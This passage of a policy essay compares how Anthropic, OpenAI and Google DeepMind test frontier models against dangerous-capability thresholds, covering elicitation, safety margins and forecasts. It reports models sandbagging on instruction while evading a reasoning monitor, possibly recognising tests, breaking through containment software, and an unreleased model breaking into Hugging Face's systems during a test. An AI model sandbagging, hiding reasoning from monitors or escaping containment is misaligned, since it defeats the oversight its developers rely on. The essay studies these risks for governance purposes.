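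This is close to the standard that Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could meet for misuse, but the word "extrapolate" makes it easier to satisfy. Researchers need only enough resources to estimate what an attacker could do, not as many as the attacker has, and the policy lets them choose how to make the estimate.

Under the last criterion, Anthropic informally forecasts how likely further training and elicitation are to improve the results before the next full round of testing. In a footnote, Anthropic says it aims to improve these forecasts until "they can be relied upon for risk judgments", so it evidently did not think they were reliable enough yet. The policy does not specify what should happen if a model is forecast to reach the threshold before the next round, though Anthropic would then struggle to argue that the threshold was far away.

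Anthropic also leaves what it calls headroom below the threshold, in case someone modifies the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steals it in the months after the test and improves it. The headroom only has to cover "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. It therefore excludes a state's private tools and surprising advances. Anthropic acknowledged that these future effects were very difficult to estimate.

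The elicitation criterion corresponds to the 8 points for a misuse actor in the opening section's worked example, and the headroom and forecasts correspond to the 7 points for later gains. Nothing in section 3.2 corresponds to the 5 points for sampling error, because Anthropic set no confidence level that its results had to reach.

For AI research and development, Anthropic kept something closer to a fixed margin. A model would cross the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic would rule this out if the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This checkpoint is easier to test than the threshold, but it stops being useful once models reach it.

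Anthropic's staff then write up the findings in a Capability Report, where they must make a positive case that the model is far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to accept that case. If a model is only just below the threshold, the officer may allow less than the usual fourfold growth before the next test. If they reject the case, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold, applies the ASL-3 safeguards and checks that the model doesn't need the level above.

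Unlike a fixed buffer, this standard puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer itself does the testing, makes the argument and accepts it.

### The rule in use: Claude Opus 4 and after

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025 with the same four criteria. Later that month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A footnote in the policy had anticipated a period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still could not rule out the risk.

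In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained why the question was hard to settle for biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

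A rule requiring proof of danger would have left Claude Opus 4 at ASL-2 throughout this period. The rule-out standard let Anthropic decide without that proof. A false alarm was tolerable because Anthropic had the safeguards ready and reports that it could implement ASL-3 at a reasonable cost.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic still did not treat the threshold as crossed. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

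This was a reasonable precaution, since crossing the threshold would have required a similar document arguing that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. It also shows how much the rule-out standard depends on what counts as ruling something out. Anthropic's doubts about biological weapons led it to act as if the model had crossed that threshold, but it concluded that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold despite growing doubts there too.

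### Version 3.0 onward: strong arguments and Risk Reports

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

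Under the policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It sets out the evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic has made several smaller revisions since. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still listed as the newest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Version 3.4 has no buffer and no counterpart to the elicitation and forecasting criteria of section 3.2. The sixfold buffer and the 1% figure appear only in the changelog, as past practices.

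| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of elicitation | Close to Anthropic's best techniques | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers, without safety training | No stated standard |
| Margin below the threshold | Six times effective compute | "Sufficiently far" below, with no number | None stated |
| Forecast of later gains | Internal and non-binding, before each training run | Informal, up to the next full round of testing | Not required |
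| When Anthropic looks again | After fourfold growth, and every three months | After fourfold growth or six months | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra updates for significantly more capable models |
| If testers can't rule a capability out | No general rule; a triggered test leads to a pause unless safeguards are ready | Treat the threshold as crossed | No automatic consequence |

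The loss of these criteria matters less for the risk that a model helps with known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now promises to keep protections against that risk at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones, whatever the next test shows, so a low score caused by under-elicitation would do little harm.

Under-elicitation could do more harm at the next threshold, which concerns new types of chemical and biological weapons. Since version 3.3, a model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic describes such a team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. This definition is better than most because it names the actor and its resources. But the policy no longer requires testers to show that they have tried as hard as such a team would to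 draw out the model's capabilities.

Anthropic has moved away from test scores for its AI research threshold. In version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and it's plausible that automation is largely responsible. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, double the rate would mean 81-fold growth. Under-elicitation is less of a problem for a measure like this, because Anthropic's own staff have a strong incentive to get as much work out of their models as they can. But an observed doubling comes too late to serve as a warning.

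The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 listed them only as a capability to investigate, and version 3.0 dropped them. In AISI's work, bigger token budgets made the largest difference in cybersecurity, so the policy now omits the risk for which under-elicitation is easiest to demonstrate.

A strong argument about misuse would have to deal with most of what section 3.2 required. For example, a convincing argument that thieves will not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights has to consider what they could do after fine-tuning the model. Version 3.4 mentions modified weights in its recommendations on new types of weapons. But whoever writes the argument can now decide how much elicitation is enough, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment is. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework.

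### Risk Reports in practice

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, directly acknowledges that under-elicitation is possible. Its argument about misaligned models starts from the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among other limitations of this argument, it lists that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A model that recognises a test could sandbag, and more scaffolding or tokens would not necessarily reveal the sandbagging.

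Under section 3.2, doubts like these about a capability threshold could be enough to trigger stronger safeguards. In a Risk Report, they become part of an overall judgement, and the policy sets no level of doubt at which the argument fails.

Anthropic has used the reports to correct its earlier risk assessments. In the August report, it raised one of its risk levels from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including cyberattacks that three of them carried out during internal tests. Such incidents provide useful evidence about how models behave, but only after the behavior has occurred.

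The same report disclosed a failure in the safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were missing from these chats over 11 months, and that Anthropic downgraded the verdict of its February report as a result. Keeping protections on all the time is a good substitute for measuring capability precisely, but when they fail, the risk again depends on what the unprotected model can do.

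### The case for the change and its critics

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rewrite. One is that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. When models approached a threshold, Anthropic often could not tell whether they had crossed it. It applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.

The other reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Some safeguards for more capable models may also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

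These two problems make each other worse under a rule-out standard. As capability becomes harder to measure, doubt alone will trigger the safeguards more often. That was acceptable for Claude Opus 4 because ASL-3 was achievable. If the next level is not achievable, the same rule would require Anthropic to stop because of a capability the model may not have.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive applies to elicitation, since a company has less reason to look hard for a dangerous capability if finding it could have those consequences. Version 3.0 weakens the link between a finding and a pause, which may make Anthropic's testing more candid.

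Williams and Freund, writing on the research blog of GovAI, a governance research organisation, were nevertheless critical at first. They were mainly concerned that Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, making it more likely to deploy a dangerous model. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments and use Anthropic as an excuse. They became more positive on closer reading, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and partly because the old promise had always had an escape clause. Since version 2.0, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

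They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to make promises a company won't keep in practice. That is a fair defence of dropping the pause, but it doesn't explain dropping the testing criteria as well. Anthropic could match realistic attackers' elicitation, test models without safety training and forecast the next few months whatever its competitors did. It had already promised to do all three, and none of them requires a precise buffer.

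The criteria would also make Risk Reports easier to check. Williams and Freund object that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting, with Anthropic setting its own goals and judging its own progress. The policy requires an outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits information readers would need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, has been able to request other reviews since April 2026. Without a stated standard for elicitation, reviewers will have to decide for themselves how hard Anthropic should have tried to draw out a model's capabilities.

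## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: test results as a lower bound

Neither version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a numerical safety margin. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a group of its senior staff judges whether the model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, based on this group's judgement, OpenAI tightened security around an unreleased model, Astra, before it knew whether the model had crossed the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks.

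### Worst-case tests and forecasts in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Testers had to grade each model with and without its safeguards. For the grade without safeguards, they looked for the "worst known case", using both risk-specific prompts and versions of the model fine-tuned for the misuse in question.

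This standard covered only techniques that testers already knew, so OpenAI relied on frequent tests and forecasts to account for later gains. OpenAI (2023) promised to test again whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests. OpenAI's Preparedness team also had to forecast changes in risk and send a monthly report to the company's leadership and board.

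A forecast alone could trigger action. If OpenAI expected to reach High risk, it had to harden its security by the time it did. If it expected to reach Critical, it needed enough safeguards by then to bring the risk back down to High. OpenAI explained that such measures take time to put in place. The forecast therefore provided a margin in time rather than in test scores, although OpenAI set no minimum lead time.

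### Version 2: indicators and judgement

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is still the latest. It keeps only the High and Critical levels, and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs safeguards during development.

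Tests should approximate what OpenAI's assumed adversary could get out of the model. Testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. They also consider what access the adversary will have, so they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights, as it did with gpt-oss. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to test fine-tuned versions whether or not it planned to release the weights. Anthropic's second policy required testers to consider what a thief could achieve by fine-tuning stolen weights, but version 2 of OpenAI's framework does not require this for closed models.

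Because elicitation techniques keep improving, OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. Barnett and Thiergart reached the same conclusion about tests in general. OpenAI says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments but does not explain how. It also promises to watch for better techniques and reassess its tests "as needed".

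Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI calls these scalable evaluations, and wanted them because it was releasing models more often. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. OpenAI can check the automated results with slower "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations.

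The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. If no automated test reaches its indicative threshold, version 2 allows the group to clear the model without a deep dive. This is odd for a framework that treats scores as lower bounds, because low scores are the results that under-elicitation is most likely to have distorted.

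OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision. Accounts differ on who now does the underlying work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Version 2 requires no margin between a model's score and a threshold. OpenAI could build one in by setting an indicative threshold well below the score it would expect from a dangerous model, but it does not commit to doing so. Its plan for sandbagging comes closest to a margin. If a model deliberately underperforms on tests, OpenAI would either find a way to elicit its full ability or use "a conservative upper bound" on its results. OpenAI does not explain how it would calculate that bound.

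Version 2 also drops the monthly report and doesn't require OpenAI to make forecasts regularly or to look a set number of months ahead. A forecast can still lead OpenAI to test a model during development, and a model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold.

| | Beta version (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
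|---|---|---|
| Quality of elicitation | "Worst known case", including versions fine-tuned for misuse | What the expected adversary could extract, with few refusals and the best current scaffolds |
| Margin below the threshold | None stated | None stated |
| Forecast of later gains | Ongoing, with a monthly report | Not required, but a forecast can trigger tests and safeguards |
| When OpenAI tests again | After any non-trivial change, including a doubling of effective compute | Before covered releases, and "as needed" |
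| If testers can't rule a capability out | No general rule | No general rule; the advisory group can request a deep dive |

OpenAI had not published a third version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published a separate document for California and EU rules. In August, it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's description of the model and the tests it ran, published on 17 November, still uses the High and Critical thresholds.

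### Treating models as High without proof

OpenAI has often treated a model as having crossed a threshold when the evidence was inconclusive, although version 2 of the framework has no rule-out standard that would require this. It first did so in biology, where a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching this level. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. It did the same with GPT-5 in August, although it acknowledged in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way.

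OpenAI later extended this approach to cybersecurity. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would therefore plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. The 49-point rise would have exceeded even a 40-point margin set in August, whereas the planning assumption applied to the next model however much its score rose. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

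The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give a detailed example of such a decision. OpenAI ran four written tests of practical laboratory knowledge and set most of the indicative thresholds at the 80th-percentile expert score. Because Astra refused some of the questions, OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as a success.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
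|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge of weapons-related methods | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the outcome on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra would otherwise have fallen well short. In effect, OpenAI bases each test's margin on how often the model refused, which gives 27 points on this test and 4 on ProtocolQA. This method is sensible, but it accounts only for refusals, not for gains from better scaffolds or later techniques.

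Counting every refusal as a success is also deliberately harsh. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions when calculating scores. If all the refusals on the tacit-knowledge test had originally scored zero, that method would give about 86%, still above the threshold.

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so as a precaution OpenAI decided to treat it as High. OpenAI noted that two of the tests may no longer distinguish between strong models, and that laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion. A written test can overstate how much a model would help a novice in the laboratory, so a score may exaggerate the danger even if it is a lower bound on what the model can do in the test.

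### Astra and the Critical threshold

A Critical finding has much larger consequences. Under version 2, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The 2023 version required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which would have been almost impossible to demonstrate.

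OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, but published no scores. It tightened controls on network access and the model's weights, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

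OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a wider slowdown. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

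OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to a recent incident in which a different unreleased OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without that incident, OpenAI might have slowed down much less. The doubts about Astra more clearly affected the security rules for Astra's own workloads and the extension of monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

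It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully complied with the framework. Version 2 requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. That may be compatible with the requirement, since on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out the capability, and version 2 does not cover that case. OpenAI may also have regarded its new requirements as the Critical standard it still had to specify. But it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it released Astra without publishing an update.

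#### How OpenAI settled the question

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the capability.

The automated tests did not settle the matter. One of them, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but OpenAI suspected that memorisation had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that.

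OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses to contain its models, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one.

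The strongest evidence came from long attempts on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel to attack, with web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. Astra gained elevated privileges on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

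This finding depended heavily on how long the experts waited. They would have recorded a failure on the browser if they had stopped after a day, and a success against a weakened target if they had stopped after 30 hours. This is the same problem AISI found with token budgets, and it supports OpenAI's view that a test result is a lower bound.

Outside testing gave more mixed results. Irregular, the security company that also worked with AISI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the challenges Astra solved involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

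These failures do not contradict OpenAI's conclusion, since Astra may only have needed more time or better tools. It is less clear whether the evidence satisfies the words "many" and "hardened". OpenAI published detailed accounts of two successful attacks on products it considered hardened, and relied on Irregular's results for the claim about many systems. A stricter reader could have decided that Astra had not quite reached the threshold. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, even though it then needed stronger safeguards.

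OpenAI then had to show that those safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

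Critical is the highest level, so further under-elicitation could not change Astra's cybersecurity rating. It could still affect whether the safeguards are adequate, since an attack that gets past them will do more damage if the model is more capable than OpenAI thinks.

### How large the error might be

A developer who knows that a score is a lower bound still doesn't know how far it is below the model's true capability. In the opening section's worked example, a model scored 42% against a threshold of 60%, so it has crossed the threshold if the elicitation gap is at least 18 points. If 42% is a lower bound, the developer knows only that the gap is zero or more. The same would be true if the model had scored 2 points below the threshold or 50 points below it.

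OpenAI could reasonably reply that it does not need to know the size of the gap, because it acts before it has proof. Suppose the advisers think there is a 10% chance that the gap is at least 18 points. They will treat the model as having crossed the threshold if they accept only a 5% chance of missing a dangerous model, but not if they accept a 20% chance.

Either way, the advisers are using a margin, which depends on how large they think the gap could be and how much risk they will accept. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the gap is at least 22 points and a 20% chance that it is at least 14. If they accept a 5% risk, they will act when a model comes within 22 points of the threshold. If they accept a 20% risk, they will wait until it comes within 14.

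This kind of margin has an advantage over a fixed one because the advisers can widen it for a test where extra computing time makes a large difference and narrow it where extra effort achieves little. They can also consider evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, such as the rise from 27% to 76% in three months. Anthropic abandoned its fixed buffer partly because nobody could justify the number.

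But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's margin is 14 points or 22, because OpenAI publishes neither its estimate of the gap nor the risk it will accept. It could narrow the margin under commercial pressure unnoticed by outsiders. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that version 2 of the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't state how much assurance it needs that its safeguards work.

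OpenAI's record so far suggests that its advisers lean towards caution. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it applied biology safeguards without proof that they were needed. With Astra, it also accepted delays and large computing costs. In each case, however, something had already alarmed the testers. Astra's scores, for example, were far above its predecessor's. If testers badly under-elicit a model, its scores will look unremarkable and may give the advisers no reason to worry, whereas a fixed margin would still apply.

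#### Critical capability in biology

OpenAI decided that Astra was not Critical in biology. A model is Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction, three of them new, and Astra did not meet the indicative threshold on any of them.

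Astra came closest on a test of whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. It fell much further short on the other three tests. OpenAI also ran those three on a helpful-only model to make sure that refusals had not lowered the scores. On one of them, for example, the better of the two models scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

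OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical. That is probably right, since Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the closest test and all four results support the same conclusion. But in its published reasoning, OpenAI does not allow for better elicitation or explain why 0.072 is far enough. OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for three of these tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

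An older test, which OpenAI was retiring, gives some reason for doubt. Astra had to pick the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target. It scored 0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Random guessing would presumably be right about a fifth of the time, so Astra's score is weak evidence about its knowledge of biology and more likely reflects how it approached the task. OpenAI had good reasons to retire the test, but similar problems are harder to notice when a score is low rather than zero.

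Sandbagging could also lower these scores. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably would not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

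Astra sandbagged on instruction, and OpenAI did not report that it did so on its own initiative. Version 2 calls for a conservative upper bound only if a model both can sandbag and tends to, so OpenAI did not need one for Astra under that definition. But if a model can hide its sandbagging, testers will also struggle to establish whether it has the tendency. The 16-point fall is larger than the 9 points by which Astra missed the ProtocolQA threshold, although the comparison is rough because the two tests are different.

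In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises the same concern about the next model. He worries that sandbagging and awareness of being tested may have affected GPT-6.2's biology results. He thinks the models probably don't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident.

#### When precaution comes too late

OpenAI can act before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold and still act too late. GPT-6 Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra crossed it 75 days later. The short notice probably did little harm, because the High threshold for self-improvement requires only security controls that OpenAI already needed for its High biology models. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had worked out new safeguards, so a few weeks' warning could be far too short.

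The cybersecurity case had the same weakness. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development, but it reached its conclusion about Astra only after the model existed and its staff were using it. OpenAI then had to pause some of that work because it decided the controls on it were too weak. A required forecast, or a margin that triggered the safeguards at a lower score, could have put them in place before the work began.

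## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: alerts set below the threshold

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework creates a safety margin by setting an alert threshold below each main capability threshold. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets closer scrutiny. At least five Gemini models have reached an alert threshold since 2025. Google concluded that none of the five had crossed the main threshold, although in one case it could not rule this out at first.

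The main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, Google works out how a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the cyber CCL, for example, if its help with high-impact attacks would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

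Google uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The alert threshold should be low enough that a model triggers the alert at least one round of testing before it reaches the CCL.

### From a sixfold buffer to an unstated one

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design the tests so that it was confident a model would trigger them before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

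The buffer was therefore the same size as the interval between tests. In the earlier example of Anthropic's buffer, the threshold was 600 units of effective compute. With Google DeepMind's interval, a model tested at 99 units could grow to 594 before the next test. That leaves almost no margin for under-elicitation, whereas Anthropic's shorter interval left a factor of 1.5.

Fine-tuning could more than use up the remaining margin. Anthropic's rough estimate of the yearly gain from post-training enhancements implies a factor of about 1.3 over three months. A model that gained this on top of nearly sixfold growth would reach the equivalent of about 780 units, well past the CCL, before its next test. This is a worst case, because Google had promised only a minimum distance between its alerts and the CCL and could have set the alerts lower.

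Google dropped both intervals in 2025. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Version 3.1 adds the condition that Google must believe the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk.

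This makes it harder to work out how large the buffer should be. The alert has to cover all the progress a model could make before the next assessment, but that assessment no longer has a set date. Version 3.1 describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier than our CCLs" but does not specify how much earlier. Google may also base the alert on expert judgement rather than a score.

### What happens after an alert

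Under version 1.0, an alert led to a response plan. If the necessary safeguards weren't ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests.

Under version 3.1, Google's experts assess how close the model is to the CCL, and their assessment shapes the response plan. Google expects most plans to centre on safeguards, such as monitoring and stronger security, but it sets no minimum response or deadline. A model that has reached an alert but no higher level still counts as acceptable for release. Google must produce a safety case (a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level) only when a model reaches the CCL.

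If the experts decide that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert, which can be sensible. Suppose Google sets the alert at 50% on a test because it thinks the CCL corresponds to 60%. A model scores 52%, and closer study shows that a model at the CCL would score about 75%. Google could then move the alert to 65% and keep a 10-point buffer. But if the CCL does correspond to 60%, moving the alert to 58% would leave a buffer of only 2 points. Outsiders couldn't tell these two changes apart without published numbers.

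### Elicitation and forecasts

Version 1.0 came close to defining a critical capability level (CCL) by what a model could achieve with any "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. But Google was still working to give its testers state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, and listed this as future work.

Version 3.0 says Google will "seek to" give models appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations, so that its tests reflect the systems people are likely to build. Version 3.1 adds computing time during use, which matters given AISI's results on token budgets, and ties the effort to the specific threats Google has identified. Neither wording sets a minimum. Version 3.1 also doesn't require tests on a helpful-only model, whereas OpenAI's framework calls for testing a model that almost never refuses.

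Google explicitly accepts that attackers may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into assessing the risk, so its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try harder than its own staff. It therefore also uses evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own research.

A model reaches one of the AI research CCLs only when it "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, so evidence of reaching it may arrive late, as with Anthropic's measure of research progress. For earlier warning, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) relied on five research engineering tasks. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each, and Google kept the best result for most tasks. The total was "substantially below" an alert threshold that Google did not disclose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety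 & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it.

No version of the framework requires Google to estimate when a model will reach a CCL. In 2024, Google planned to take steps towards such forecasts. Since then, the alert has served as a rough forecast, because it indicates that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. Google may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up.

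| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of elicitation | State-of-the-art techniques planned | "Appropriate" scaffolding and other augmentations | Also "appropriate" computing time, matched to specific threats |
| Margin below the threshold | Six times effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Alert threshold at an unstated distance | Alert threshold "marginally earlier" |
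| Forecast of later gains | Planned | Only through the alert | Only through the alert |
| When Google tests again | After sixfold growth, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | New frontier models, and later versions with material improvements | The same, if the improvement could also undermine the case for accepting the risk |
| If testers can't rule a capability out | No general rule | Apply safeguards, according to the Gemini 3 Pro report | No general rule |

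### Tracked Capability Levels

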